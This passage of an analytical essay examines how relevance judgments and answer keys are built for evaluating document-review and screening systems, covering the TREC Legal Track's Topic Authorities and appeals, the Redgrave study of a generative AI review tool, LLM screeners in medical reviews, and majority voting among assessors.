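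Fresh judgments can help distinguish progress from overfitting. A new system that scores 0.85 with the official judgments has probably improved if it also beats its rivals with the new ones. If its lead disappears, it may only be fitted to the official assessors' habits. For the 2019 test, eight researchers made about 9,000 decisions to carry out this check.

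## One authoritative assessor

An evaluation can avoid disagreement between assessors by letting one person decide what is relevant. The obvious choice is the person with the information need, since the search is meant to satisfy them. TREC's ordinary tests do this when the person who wrote a topic also judges its documents. Disagreement from other people then doesn't make the answer key wrong, but the key still contains the topic writer's careless mistakes.

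In a lawsuit, the opponent needs the information, but the producing side's lawyers decide which documents meet the request and are responsible for the result. Cameron notes that US and English court rules require them to make a reasonable check that their disclosure is sound. An answer key that treats the lead lawyer as the authority therefore records what the producing side believes it must disclose, which may be less than the opponent wanted. The STAIRS test avoided this problem because its lawyers were searching for documents they needed themselves.

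### The Topic Authority

In 2008, TREC's Legal Track, a series of tests on requests for documents in lawsuits, began judging relevance from the lead lawyer's point of view. According to Hogan, Brassil and colleagues (2008), in *H5 at TREC 2008 Legal Interactive*, relevance in earlier years had depended on a consensus of the reviewers, so nobody could fully define it until the task was over. Under the track's new rules, *TREC-2008 Legal Track Interactive Task* (2008), one attorney, the Topic Authority, defined each topic's intent and scope. Teams could consult this attorney before deciding whether each document in the collection was relevant.

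In an ordinary TREC test, a system has only the written topic to work from. In the 2008 exercise, teams could also question the lawyer, so a team with mediocre software could beat one with better software by asking better questions. The scores therefore measured the whole process, including the conversation, which is closer to how document review works in practice.

Hogan and colleagues worked for H5, a San Francisco company that took part. Their topic was a request for all documents, out of about 6.9 million, that mentioned retail marketing campaigns for cigarettes. Each team could spend up to ten hours with the Topic Authority, and H5 used 8 hours and 10 minutes. One team member, called the proxy, learned what the Topic Authority considered relevant and taught it to H5's assessors. The assessors then judged 7,992 documents to train the software.

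The proxy asked the Topic Authority whether she worried more about being accused of withholding relevant documents or of handing over irrelevant ones. She worried more about withholding, which favoured a broad reading of the request. They then worked through examples of shops, marketing activities and campaigns, and agreed, for instance, that the name of one campaign, "Marlboro Ranch", was enough to make a document relevant but the word "campaign" was not.

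In the seventh week, the proxy gave her 16 documents to test whether they still agreed. They agreed on 14. One disagreement was a mistake by an H5 assessor, but the other was a real difference about advertising in the media. H5 had required a document to name both a specific brand and a specific publication, such as a plan to advertise Lucky Strike in *Newsweek*. The Topic Authority now thought one was enough, so a plan to advertise Marlboro in an unnamed magazine became relevant. H5 changed its guidelines and corrected its training data. Its estimate of the number of relevant documents rose from about 673,000 in week six to 729,000 in week eight.

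Hogan and colleagues had expected the definition of relevance to change somewhat, because the documents and discussion inevitably influence an authority. They describe the proxy and the Topic Authority as building the definition together. This makes sense for a law firm serving a client, but it causes a problem in a test, because a team that helps shape the definition gains an advantage unrelated to searching. Other teams also lose marks for following the old definition if they don't hear about a change.

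Even after eight hours of discussion, H5 may not have fully matched the Topic Authority's judgment. Its official recall was 62.4% (confidence interval 57.9% to 66.8%) and its precision 81.0%, while its own estimates were 68.7% (64.5% to 73.0%) and 82.3%. Hogan and colleagues say the differences are well within the confidence interval, but this is too generous for recall, where each estimate lies outside the other's interval. Sampling error alone would produce a recall gap this large only about one time in twenty.

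### When somebody else trains the system

The authority rarely has time to judge thousands of documents, so a stand-in usually trains the software. Roegiest, Cormack and colleagues tested how much this matters by re-analysing data from earlier studies (*Impact of Surrogate Assessments on High-Recall Retrieval*, 2015). They trained software in a single batch on either the authority's judgments or a stand-in's, had it rank the documents, and scored each ranking against the authority's judgments. A reader often had to go much further down the list to reach the same recall when a single stand-in, rather than the authority, had trained the software.

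Suppose, for example, that a request asks for complaints about a drug's side effects. The authority counts both formal complaints and passing remarks in emails, but the stand-in counts only formal complaints. The software learns from the stand-in's judgments that passing remarks are irrelevant and ranks all of them near the bottom, including thousands that the stand-in never read.

Roegiest and colleagues reduced the damage either by using several stand-ins, since one may include documents that another leaves out, or by having the stand-in mark borderline documents as relevant. With these changes, the rankings sometimes matched or beat those produced when the authority trained the system.

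They also swapped the roles, making the former stand-in the authority, and the results still held. If the original authority had simply been better at recognising relevant documents, we would expect training by that person to keep some advantage after the swap. The result suggests instead that software does best when the same person trains it and supplies the answer key, because that person has one idea of relevance throughout. The experiments covered only software that learns in a single batch, so the effect may differ in size for continuous active learning.

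This complicates any comparison of two systems that different people have trained or instructed. One system may score higher because it is better, or because its trainer thinks more like the authority.

### The Redgrave study

A 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave LLP raises this problem. Robert Keeling and three colleagues compared aiR for Review, a generative AI tool sold by the software company Relativity, with a team of 24 contract reviewers who used Relativity's older active-learning software. Both reviewed the same 45,004 documents from a public archive of opioid industry papers. Keeling explains in *Results Are In* that a responsive document had to contain evidence that somebody had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded federal requirements. Mentioning opioids or sales was not enough.

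One lawyer spent about 18 hours on the AI review, writing instructions for the tool and having it label every document. The human team spent about 1,123 hours over seven working days. Cimplifi, the company that supplied the team, reports in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) that the reviewers did not know they were part of a study.

A subject-matter expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the AI tool's output, and found 73 responsive. His decisions were the answer key. The document counts in the table follow from the percentages that Keeling and colleagues reported.

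| In the sample of 1,000 | AI tool | Reviewers with older software |
|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 224 | 120 |
| Expert agreed | 64 | 47 |
| Missed, according to the expert | 9 | 26 |
| Recall | 87.7% | 64.4% |
| Precision | 28.6% | 39.2% |

The 95% confidence interval for recall is 77.9% to 94.2% for the AI tool and 52.3% to 75.3% for the reviewers, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. But these intervals are calculated as if the expert's answers were all correct, so they don't account for any mistakes he made or for the possibility that another expert would have read the criterion differently.

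The human team's own check, which sampled only the documents it had set aside, had put its recall at 100%.

### Two reviews with different tasks

Cormack and Grossman obtained the data from Redgrave and reanalysed them. Their main objection is that the two reviews had different tasks. In the human review, a document counted as found only if the software selected it and a contract reviewer then marked it responsive. In the AI review, selection by the tool was enough. Cormack and Grossman call the first arrangement "filtered" and the second "unfiltered", and calculated recall for both tools under both.

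| Who makes the final decision | AI tool's recall | Older software's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Contract reviewers (filtered) | 59.5% | 64% |
| The software (unfiltered) | 88% | 97.2% |

The older software had shown the reviewers about 71 of the expert's 73 responsive documents, and they rejected about 24 of them. Reviewers had therefore read nearly all of the documents that the human review missed. The AI tool would also have lost about 20 of its 64 documents if the same reviewers had made the final decision. In an earlier dispute with Keeling about older review software, Grossman and Cormack had argued more generally that manually screening the software's results raises precision but lowers recall.

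To reach 97.2% in the unfiltered figures, the older software had to return all 34,409 documents that the reviewers had read in the main review. That was about three quarters of the collection, and its precision would have been only about 9%. Cormack and Grossman accept that producing or reviewing so many documents would probably cost too much to be reasonable. The AI tool selected about 22% of the collection, so the unfiltered figures do not show that the older software is better.

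It is fairer to compare the tools' recall when both return the same number of documents. Cormack and Grossman plotted this as a gain curve, which shows how recall rises as a reader goes further down a ranked list. The older software's curve came within sampling error of the AI tool's results, and they concluded that the two are comparable. But with only 73 responsive documents, sampling error is large enough to hide a useful difference. The reanalysis removes most of the evidence that the AI tool is better at finding responsive documents, but it doesn't prove that the tools are equally good.

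Redgrave's result still matters to a law firm choosing between these two ways of working. If the expert's view is the one that counts, the AI review found more of the right documents in far fewer hours, with 88% recall after 18 hours of work. But the firm can't count on those figures if people also check the tool's output, which nobody did here. Across the whole collection, the tool selected about 10,000 documents, and seven in ten were irrelevant by the expert's standard. Keeling expects that people may review the selected documents. At the contract team's pace of 30 to 40 documents an hour, this would take another 250 to 330 hours. If those people judged as the contract team did, recall would also fall to about 60%.

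Keeling attributes the low precision partly to the collection, since only 7.3% of the sample was responsive. Redgrave had hoped for 20% to 25%. Cormack and Grossman say they know of no guidance or evidence that higher prevalence would have improved precision, but arithmetic supports Keeling. If the AI tool had accepted the same shares of responsive and irrelevant documents in a collection with 20% to 25% prevalence, its precision would have been about 56% to 63%. Cormack and Grossman's stronger point is that high precision is possible even at low prevalence. In the 2009 TREC legal exercise, between 0.3% and 1.5% of the documents were relevant to each topic, yet systems reached 67% to 88% precision. The comparison is rough, because the requests were different and Topic Authorities had corrected the TREC answer key on appeal.

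### Whose idea of relevance won

The expert, the contract reviewers and the lawyer who instructed the AI tool may each have understood the criterion differently. The reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert called responsive, and he rejected 61% of the ones they called responsive. The overlap between the two sets of responsive documents was 0.322. With the reviewers' decisions as ground truth, the expert would have scored 39% recall and 66% precision.

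The lawyer who wrote the AI tool's instructions was also standing in for the expert, much like the people who trained the software in Roegiest and colleagues' experiments. The AI tool may have scored well partly because this lawyer and the expert interpreted the criterion similarly. Outsiders can't easily investigate this, because Redgrave has kept the instructions and how it developed them confidential. The study also covered only one set of instructions, one review team and one legal matter. Cormack and Grossman add that the opioid lawsuits were widely reported, so the results may not carry over to less publicized cases.

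They also tested their own method, S-CAL, which learns from a fixed sample of human decisions and then labels the rest of the collection. They trained it on 2,000 of the contract reviewers' decisions, which would have taken the team roughly 50 to 65 hours. It performed about as well as the AI tool. Its overlap with the expert was 0.361, higher than that of the reviewers whose decisions it was trained on.

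The AI tool's overlap with the expert depended on how Cormack and Grossman interpreted its labels. When they included documents that the tool had labelled "marginal" or had failed to process, which they had to do to reproduce the 88% recall, the overlap was only 0.275. When they counted only documents labelled "responsive" or "highly responsive", it was 0.421, the highest of all. The sample is too small to rank the methods reliably by these figures, and they don't show that S-CAL agreed with the expert more than the AI tool did.

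The overlaps also cast doubt on "Better Than TAR. Nearly Expert", a headline Keeling and his colleagues used for an article about the study. (TAR is technology-assisted review.) An overlap of 0.275 is ordinary for two professional reviewers who disagree about what is relevant. Even 0.421 is well below the archivist's agreement with his own earlier decisions. To establish how close the tool came to expert performance, a second expert would have to judge the same 1,000 documents blind.

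Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test* uses the study to advertise aiR, promising a 98% reduction in review hours. Keeling, co-managing partner of Redgrave and an adviser to clients on electronic evidence, presented the findings on Relativity's blog. The trade publication eDiscovery Today, which disclosed that Relativity is a sponsor, repeated them in *5 Lessons from an Independent Study of aiR for Review* (2026). Cimplifi calls itself a neutral participant, but it sells review services that combine this kind of technology with its own quality control.

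Cormack and Grossman developed S-CAL and continuous active learning, the methods that performed best in their reanalysis. They had also been publicly sceptical of using language models to find evidence. In *Does the LLMperor Have New Clothes?*, Grossman, Cormack and Baron (2024) argued that nobody would establish how well the models do this until reproducible methods had passed benchmark tests.

These interests are a reason to prefer results that other people can check, though they don't make either side wrong. Redgrave deserves credit for giving its data to likely critics. Cormack and Grossman based their software on published code, so other researchers have a starting point for repeating that part of the work. Without Redgrave's instructions, nobody outside the firm can repeat the AI review.

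### Correction or persuasion

After the expert finished his blind review, Keeling and his colleagues asked him to look again at 151 documents that he had rejected and the AI tool had selected. This time he could see the tool's reasons and the passages it cited. He changed ten decisions to responsive, moved six documents to "borderline" and kept his original decision on the other 135. The scores reported above use his original decisions.

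Keeling concludes that the tool helped the expert find responsive documents he had missed. If so, the expert originally found only 73 of at least 83 responsive documents, or 88%, about the same as the AI tool's recall. Cameron asks whether the tool's reasons were right or merely convincing. No second expert checked the ten reversals, and people tend not to examine a machine's polished arguments carefully enough, which psychologists call automation bias.

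The expert reconsidered only documents that the tool had selected, so the second look could only improve the tool's score. If we add the ten reversals to the answer key, the tool's recall rises from 88% to 89% and its precision from 29% to 33%. The human team's recall could be anywhere from 57% to 69%, depending on how many of the ten it had marked responsive. Nobody asked the expert to reconsider the nine documents that he had accepted and the tool had rejected. Nine documents are too few for a proper test of his acceptances, so the tool would also need to generate arguments against documents that both had accepted.

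He kept 135 decisions, which is evidence, as Keeling points out, that he did not simply defer to the tool. It doesn't show that the ten changes were right, because a person can reject many weak arguments and still accept a few that are persuasive but wrong. The citations make it more plausible that the changes were corrections, since somebody who reads 1,000 documents will probably overlook some important passages, and a citation lets them check what they missed. But the criterion also required a legal judgment about what each passage showed, and an argument can be wrong even when it quotes the passage accurately.

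Some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the tool's reasons, since people change their minds when they reread documents. Grossman reversed three of her decisions when she re-judged ten disputed documents from the 2009 TREC exercise. If the Redgrave expert would have changed his mind about 5% of the 151 documents on any second reading, rereading alone would account for seven or eight changes. The study had no comparison group of documents that he reread without the tool's reasons, so we can't rule this out.

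Cameron proposes an experiment that tests both directions and has an independent expert review the first expert's decisions. The experiment would be more informative if researchers also assigned the documents at random to three groups. The first expert would reread one group with arguments that the documents are responsive, one with arguments that they are not, and one with no arguments. Changes in the third group would show how often he changes his mind without seeing an argument. If he sided with whichever argument he was given, regardless of the independent expert's view, he was being persuaded. If he mainly changed decisions that the independent expert also considered wrong, and resisted bad arguments in both directions, the tool was helping him correct mistakes.

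Until somebody runs such an experiment, an authority's decisions should be final before the authority sees the output of any system under test. Otherwise, a system can raise its score by influencing those decisions. Redgrave followed this rule for its main results. The 2008 TREC exercise did not, because H5 chose the 16 documents that led the Topic Authority to broaden her definition. The new definition may well have been better, but H5 was then scored against a definition it had helped to change.

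## Adjudicating disagreements

An authoritative assessor rarely has time to judge every document but can often settle the disputed ones. In adjudication, evaluators compare two sets of judgments, accept those that match, and send the conflicts to another assessor, whose decision is final. In the running example, the perfect system and the answer key disagree about 1,290 of the 100,000 documents, so an adjudicator would read about 1.3% of the collection.

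### Appeals in the TREC Legal Track

In the Legal Track's 2009 exercise, eleven teams searched 569,034 email messages from the energy company Enron for documents that met one or more of seven requests. Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues (2009), in *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*, describe how the organisers scored them:

1. The organisers grouped the messages by which teams had selected them. Three teams give eight groups, including one that every team selected and one that no team selected. They drew a random sample from each group, for a total of 2,729 to 3,975 messages per request.
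2. Volunteers, mostly law students, and two document-review firms made the first judgments. They used the Topic Authority's guidelines.
3. The teams saw these judgments and could appeal any they disagreed with, giving written reasons.
4. The Topic Authority ruled on the appeals. Judgments that nobody appealed stood.
5. The organisers scaled the corrected sample up to the whole collection and recalculated every team's recall and precision.

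The appeals greatly changed the scores on four requests. The table is calculated from the counts that Hedin and colleagues published. "Best team" means the team with the highest final recall.

| Request | Estimated relevant messages before appeals | After | Best team's recall before appeals | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity transactions | 22,800 | 1,500 | 3.6% | 77.8% |
| Transactions under an accounting rule | 11,400 | 3,800 | 15.8% | 67.3% |
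| Financial forecasts | 3,400 | 1,700 | 15.8% | 86.5% |
| Destruction or retention of documents | 4,600 | 3,200 | 13.7% | 76.2% |

Much of the change came from messages that no team had selected. The accounting request had 564,299 of these, and the assessors read a sample of 2,600, so each sampled message stood for 217. They marked 41 as relevant, which added about 8,900 messages to the estimate of what the teams had missed. After the appeals, only three of the 41 still counted as relevant, which reduced the addition to about 650.

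A single judgment can still change the corrected figures substantially. On the commodity request, the sample of messages that no team had selected still contained one relevant message, which counted as 292 relevant messages in the recall estimate. If the Topic Authority had overturned that judgment too, the best team's recall would have been 96% instead of 78%. One more relevant message in the sample would have lowered it to 65%.

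When teams made few appeals, the initial mistakes stayed in the answer key. On a request about Enron's dealings with financial analysts, one team appealed nothing and the other appealed less than a quarter of its disagreements. The highest recall was 7.6%, and Hedin and colleagues believe the scores support no valid conclusions. A parallel exercise on tobacco-industry documents had no appeals at all. For one request, the estimated number of relevant documents rose from 95 under earlier judgments to 26,404 under the new ones. Three sampled documents, each representing about 8,000, made up more than nine-tenths of the new total. Hedin and colleagues read all three and thought none was relevant.

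### Why the adjudicator need not be a better judge

Cormack and Grossman argue that adjudication could have improved the 2009 key even if the Topic Authorities were no more competent than the first assessors. The running example supports them. A second assessor with the same error rates as the first would accept about 210 of the 300 relevant documents that only the system returned, and about 10 of the 990 irrelevant ones that only the key lists. The corrected key would have about 920 entries, of which 910 would be right. The perfect system's measured recall would rise from 41% to 99% and its precision from 70% to 91%.

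The corrected key is better than the first because it works like a majority vote among the first assessor, the system and the second assessor, with the second assessor consulted only where the other two differ. If the second assessor had judged the whole collection alone, that key would have been as bad as the first.

However, nobody re-examines the mistakes that the system shares with the key. The next table gives recall and then precision for the three systems described earlier and for the poor system that tied with the perfect one on the original key. The third column shows each system's scores after the second assessor rules only on that system's own conflicts with the key. The last column shows the scores after the second assessor rules on every document where any of the four systems conflicts with the key, with all four scored against the same corrected key.

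| System | True scores | Own conflicts only | All four systems' conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100%, 100% | 99%, 91% | 98%, 79% |
| Repeats half of the key's mistakes | 85%, 63% | 99.6%, 97% | 86%, 51% |
| Repeats all of the key's mistakes | 70%, 41% | 100%, 100% | 73%, 35% |
| Poor system | 29%, 29% | 71%, 70% | 37%, 30% |

When each system has its own corrected key, the perfect system now ranks above the poor one but still below the two systems that repeat the key's mistakes. With a shared corrected key, the perfect system's disagreements expose mistakes that the others had in common with the first assessor, and all four systems rank correctly. However, the poor system's disagreements send 410 correct entries to the second assessor, who wrongly removes about 123 of them, which lowers the perfect system's precision to 79%. Adjudication is therefore safer when the test includes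 several systems that work in different ways, but it still can't expose a mistake that all of them share with the key.

Evaluators can look for shared mistakes by giving the adjudicator a random sample of documents on which the system and the key agree. For the system that repeats half of the mistakes, this would quickly reveal the wrong acceptances, because 41% of the documents that it and the key both accept are irrelevant. Shared omissions are much harder to find, because only 150 of the 98,160 documents that both reject are relevant. A random sample of 100 of these rejected documents has about a 14% chance of containing a relevant one.

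### The 2011 comparison and its critics

Grossman and Cormack used the corrected 2009 judgments to compare people with technology-assisted review. They took five results, four from a University of Waterloo team that included Cormack and one from H5, the company that had taken part in 2008. They then used the same key to score the first-pass reviewers, estimating how those reviewers would have done on the whole collection. Their comparison, published in 2011, gave these figures for recall and precision:

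| Request | Technology-assisted team | First-pass reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Commodity transactions | Waterloo: 78%, 91% | Mostly law students: 76%, 5% |
| Accounting rule | Waterloo: 67%, 88% | Mostly law students: 80%, 27% |
| Financial forecasts | Waterloo: 87%, 69% | Review firm: 25%, 13% |
| Destruction of documents | H5: 76%, 84% | Review firm: 37%, 26% |
| Football and gambling | Waterloo: 76%, 91% | Review firm: 79%, 89% |
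| Average | 77%, 85% | 59%, 32% |

Team members had read an average of 1.9% of the collection. The difference in average recall was not statistically significant, but the difference in precision was very large. In their 2020 guide for lawyers, Grossman and Cormack report that courts in the United States, Ireland, the United Kingdom and Australia have approved technology-assisted review, citing this work.

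Critics said that the reviewers were unskilled or poorly supervised. One volunteer on the commodity request did mark 64% of a batch relevant when the average was 9%, apparently because they were looking for documents on all seven requests. The organisers discarded that batch, so it did not affect the comparison. Inexperience doesn't easily explain the remaining errors, because professional firms had the lowest recall, on the forecasts and destruction requests.

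Cormack and Grossman attribute the low scores before the appeals to ordinary error rates. Their typical assessor recognises more than 70% of relevant documents and wrongly accepts far fewer than 1% of the others. But the published counts don't fit this explanation well. By the Topic Authorities' rulings, the reviewers wrongly accepted nearly 4% of the messages that no team had selected on the commodity request, and about 1.5% on the accounting request. On the forecasts and destruction requests, they wrongly accepted only about 0.5% but missed most of the relevant messages. The reviewers were worse than the typical assessor in one respect on each of the four requests, so a better-run manual review might have done better.

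The critics also objected that the Topic Authorities' rulings were not blind. The Topic Authorities knew that a team had challenged each decision and read that team's reasons, while nobody argued for the reviewer. Grossman was the Topic Authority for the destruction request, on which H5 won 200 of its 234 appeals. Grossman and Cormack later defended most of the rulings, but they weren't neutral. In 2011, they had classed one missed message as beyond argument because its writer planned to be "shredding 'till 11am", although the excerpt they printed does not mention documents.

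A few wrong rulings would change the results. On the accounting request, the appeals reversed 38 of the 41 "relevant" judgments on messages that no team had selected. If four of these reversals were wrong, Waterloo's recall would be 55% instead of 67%.

Another complaint was that the appeals favoured the teams that made them. Each team knew its provisional scores and how likely the organisers had been to sample each message, so it could concentrate on the judgments that lowered its scores most. On the commodity request, Waterloo appealed 473 decisions, while a rival, Clearwell Systems, appealed 119. Of the 77 sampled messages that only Waterloo had selected, the number judged relevant rose from 33 to 64 after the appeals. Of the 331 that only Clearwell had selected, it fell from 96 to 3.

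These changes could mean that Waterloo understood the request better, or that persistent appeals paid off. All 24 results that the teams submitted were compared, and those with more of their disagreements appealed tended to improve more, with a correlation of 0.86. Hedin and colleagues point out that a team with a good grasp of the Topic Authority's views would both search well and appeal well. Grossman and Cormack had also noted that unappealed decisions counted as correct, which gave the reviewers credit for mistakes that nobody challenged. This partly answers the complaint about the comparison with reviewers, but it doesn't help a rival team that appealed little.

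Critics also suspected that the teams had put in extraordinary effort. Waterloo's team spent about 118 hours on four requests, which is not much for a legal review, but H5 did not disclose its hours. Grossman and Cormack had chosen these two teams out of eleven because they seemed most likely to show that technology could beat manual review. They acknowledge in their 2020 guide that most of the technology-assisted methods tested at TREC did worse. The 2011 comparison is therefore good evidence that some technology-assisted reviews can find about as many relevant documents as manual review while wrongly including far fewer irrelevant ones, but not that a typical product will.

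### An archivist against himself

Cormack and Grossman's 2017 experiment, "Roger and Me", was partly an answer to these critics, and had no competing teams or appeals. Roger Christman, a senior archivist for the state of Virginia, had classified 401,960 emails from Governor Tim Kaine's administration as part of his job. He first picked out the emails under legal hold, which the state had to preserve because of the Virginia Tech shooting. He then separated archival records from the remaining emails, and finally separated restricted records from those open to the public.

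At least two years later, Christman re-judged 2,798 of the emails without seeing his earlier decisions, and his new decisions conflicted with the old ones on 901. Two months later, after reviewing more than 10,000 emails from a different department, he judged the 901 again, still without seeing his earlier decisions, and his third decision was final. The researchers had oversampled emails likely to cause disagreement and corrected for this in their estimates. For the whole collection, the estimated overlap between his first and second decisions was 0.81 for the legal hold, 0.60 for archival records and 0.64 for restricted records.

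The researchers then simulated a review with continuous active learning, using Christman's original decisions as the reviewer's. The software looked for the "knee", the point in its ranked list where relevant documents start to run out, and continued well past it. They treated the software as accepting everything before the knee and rejecting everything after it. Where this conflicted with Christman's original decision, his second decision decided between them. The answer key used his first two decisions where they agreed and otherwise used his third.

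| Classification | Christman's full review: recall, precision, emails read | Software and adjudication: recall, precision, emails read |
|---|---|---|
| Legal hold | 97%, 91%, 401,960 | 96%, 96%, 40,522 |
| Archival records | 89%, 84%, 381,819 | 90%, 89%, 332,410 |
| Restricted records | 98%, 75%, 146,594 | 95%, 80%, 38,048 |

Average precision rose by five percentage points, and the small drop in recall was not significant. The paper's text puts every difference at 0.5% or less, which must be an error. The software saved a great deal of effort on the legal hold but only 13% on archival records, because so many of the emails were records that the software had to show the reviewer most of the collection.

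Christman's first two decisions helped to produce both sets of results, and whenever those decisions agreed, the key used them without further checks. This makes the absolute scores too high, but it doesn't obviously favour either method. Christman could also have repeated the same misunderstanding in all three readings.

The experiment's other half, the simulation on the fourth TREC described earlier, avoids this problem because the reviewer, the adjudicator and the author of the key were three different people. Raising average recall from 55% to 64% took only about 750 extra judgments per topic, on top of nearly 23,000. On one topic, the two later assessors would have found 34% and 59% of the relevant documents by reading everything. When one reviewed with the software and the other settled the conflicts, recall was about the same whichever of them was the reviewer. Cormack and Grossman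 conclude that extra effort is better used to re-read documents the reviewer may have misjudged than to read much further down the software's list. With independent people, though, adjudication still left more than a third of the relevant documents unfound or rejected.

### What the adjudicator sees

Christman ruled blind, while the Topic Authorities had seen the appeals. Cormack and Grossman consider it an open question which approach is better. As with the Redgrave expert, seeing reasons may help an adjudicator correct an oversight, or it may persuade them of something wrong.

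*From Pain Relief to Multidimensional Outcomes*, a review of research on spinal cord stimulation, gives some reason to worry about informed checking. Two authors independently checked 5,719 screening decisions made with the help of AI. One changed four decisions and the other changed nine, none of them the same. Their nearly perfect kappa of 0.995 mostly reflects the decisions that both left unchanged. If the two had been good at spotting the same kinds of mistake, we would expect some of their changes to coincide.

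Adjudicators who read the reasons behind conflicting ratings don't always side with the model. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, people and the language model GPT-5-mini rated studies for flaws that could bias their results. A subject expert read both sides' reasons for 85 conflicting ratings, then sided with the people in 40 cases, sided with the model in 26, and chose a rating between the two in 19. This process was fairer than the TREC appeals, where only the team gave reasons. But no one judged the same conflicts without seeing the reasons, so we can't tell whether the reasons improved the expert's decisions.

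An adjudicator could rule blind, record the answer, and then read each side's arguments and rule again. Comparing the two answers would show how much the arguments mattered. The blind stage works better if the evaluators mix in some documents on which the system and the key agree. Otherwise, the adjudicator knows that every document is disputed and, if all the disagreements run in one direction, can also guess what each side decided.

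The scores change differently depending on which conflicts are adjudicated. Suppose the second assessor in the running example rules only on the 300 documents that the system returned and the key omits. The perfect system's precision rises from 70% to 91%, but its recall rises only from 41% to 48% because the key keeps its 990 wrong entries. If the second assessor instead rules only on those 990, recall rises to 99% and precision stays at 70%. The Redgrave expert took a second look only at documents he had rejected, so he could not find irrelevant documents that he had wrongly accepted.

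Two-way adjudication corrects both measures, but a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that the system is good. Every conflict counts against the system until the adjudicator overturns the key, so a ruling can only help the system or leave its score unchanged. Deciding each of the 1,290 conflicts by coin toss would raise recall to 63% and precision to 85% for both the perfect system and the poor one. Evaluators should therefore report how often the adjudicator sided with each party for each direction of disagreement, and should also score the original human decisions against the corrected key.

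### AI screeners in medical reviews

In *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026) adjudicated conflicts between people and GPT-5 in three orthopaedic reviews. The reviews covered shoulder surgery in patients who were still growing, elbow fractures in children, and infections after ankle replacement. Two people and GPT-5 screened 251 full papers against the same criteria. A senior author ruled on the 14 papers where any of the three disagreed, and the researchers assumed that the other 237 decisions were correct.

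The two people disagreed on seven papers, and the senior author reached the same decision as GPT-5 every time. On another seven, the two people agreed with each other but not with GPT-5, and the senior author sided with GPT-5 on four. Of those four, both people had wrongly included three and missed one that was eligible. If their joint decisions had been used as ground truth, all four would have counted as errors by GPT-5.

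GPT-5 made three mistakes by the corrected key, two wrong exclusions and one wrong inclusion. The two human screeners averaged 7.5 each, counting the four mistakes they shared and the seven papers on which only one of them was wrong. GPT-5 did better than the average human screener on these papers, provided that the senior author was right and that the three screeners never all made the same mistake. The reasons GPT-5 gave for its exclusions could also have influenced the senior author, if they were visible during adjudication.

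Vivekanantha and colleagues report that GPT-5 found 100%, 93% and 93% of the eligible papers in the three reviews. These figures cover only the last stage of screening. GPT-5 had already chosen the 251 papers from the titles and abstracts of 4,353 records, so the figures leave out any eligible studies it wrongly rejected at that stage. The two 93% figures are also imprecise. Each of those reviews had only 15 eligible papers, so the confidence interval runs from 68% to 99.8%.

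*Literature horizon scan for new scientific data on plants, microorganisms and animals* (2026) reports a search for research on new genetic techniques. A person and an AI reviewer disagreed on 43 of 650 records about plants, and a third reviewer, from the European Food Safety Authority, sided with the person on 28. The third reviewer judged that the AI had wrongly excluded 12 records, but only one proved relevant when the reviewers read the full papers. An adjudicator who sees only a title and abstract may therefore resolve a disagreement without establishing whether the study belongs in the review.

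Shared mistakes are a particular risk when both screeners are language models. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* used two versions of Meta's Llama model to screen studies, with people deciding the conflicts and the less confident cases. On a human-labelled sample, one model found 67.5% of the eligible studies and the other found 80%. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss 6.5% of the eligible studies. If the weaker model missed every study the stronger one missed, both would miss 20%, and none of those studies would be sent to a person because of a conflict.

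*Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI tools for analysing plaque in heart arteries, used the same model with the same instructions for both screening passes. The review acknowledges that agreement between the passes cannot reveal errors common to both. Both passes rejected 3,054 records, and the only check was an AI re-reading 100 of them. It found no eligible studies, but the confidence interval allows for an error rate of up to 3.6%, or about 110 missed studies, compared with the 308 added by the whole screening round.

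## Consensus among several assessors

Evaluators can have several people judge every document independently and then combine their answers by a vote or with a statistical model, instead of adjudicating conflicts.

### Majority voting

Suppose three independent assessors each judge all 100,000 documents in the running example. Each recognises 70% of the 1,000 relevant documents and wrongly accepts 1% of the others. The chance that at least two of them accept a relevant document is

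3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 78.4%

and the chance that at least two accept an irrelevant one is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.03%.

The majority's answer key marks 784 relevant documents and about 30 irrelevant ones as relevant, compared with 700 and 990 for a single assessor's. With the majority's key, a perfect system's measured recall rises from 41% to 96%. The table compares the majority rule with stricter and looser ones.

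| A document enters the key if | Relevant entries | Irrelevant entries | Perfect system's recall | Perfect system's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three accepts it | 973 | 2,940 | 25% | 97% |
| At least two accept it | 784 | 30 | 96% | 78% |
| All three accept it | 343 | 0 | 100% | 34% |

Voting corrects wrong acceptances better than omissions, because two assessors seldom accept the same irrelevant document by chance but often miss the same relevant one. Scored against a five-assessor key, the perfect system would have 99.9% recall but only 84% precision. Voting also requires many judgments, 300,000 for three assessors, although asking for a third opinion only on the about 2,380 documents where the first two disagree would produce the same key.

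A majority vote is better than one assessor's judgment only if each assessor is more likely to be right than wrong. Cormack and Grossman add that this must hold separately for relevant and irrelevant documents, whatever the other assessors decided. If each of three independent assessors recognised only 40% of the relevant documents, the majority would recognise 35%.

### When assessors share mistakes

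Assessors who received the same briefing may misread a request in the same way. Suppose that the three assessors always give the same judgment on some documents and judge independently on the rest, while each assessor's own error rates stay the same.

| Share of documents on which they judge as one | Perfect system's recall | Perfect system's precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 78% |
| 10% | 86% | 78% |
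| 25% | 74% | 76% |
| 50% | 59% | 74% |
| 100% | 41% | 70% |

Most of the gain in recall disappears well before the assessors' judgments become identical, and adding more assessors would not restore it. If they all gave the same judgment, right or wrong, on 25% of documents, the perfect system's recall would be only 79% even when measured against a key produced by a thousand assessors.

The percentage in the first column is also the correlation between two assessors' errors, which is 0 if one assessor's mistakes reveal nothing about the other's and 1 if both always make the same ones. Statisticians use the average correlation, ρ, to estimate how many independent assessors a panel of *n* is worth:

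effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

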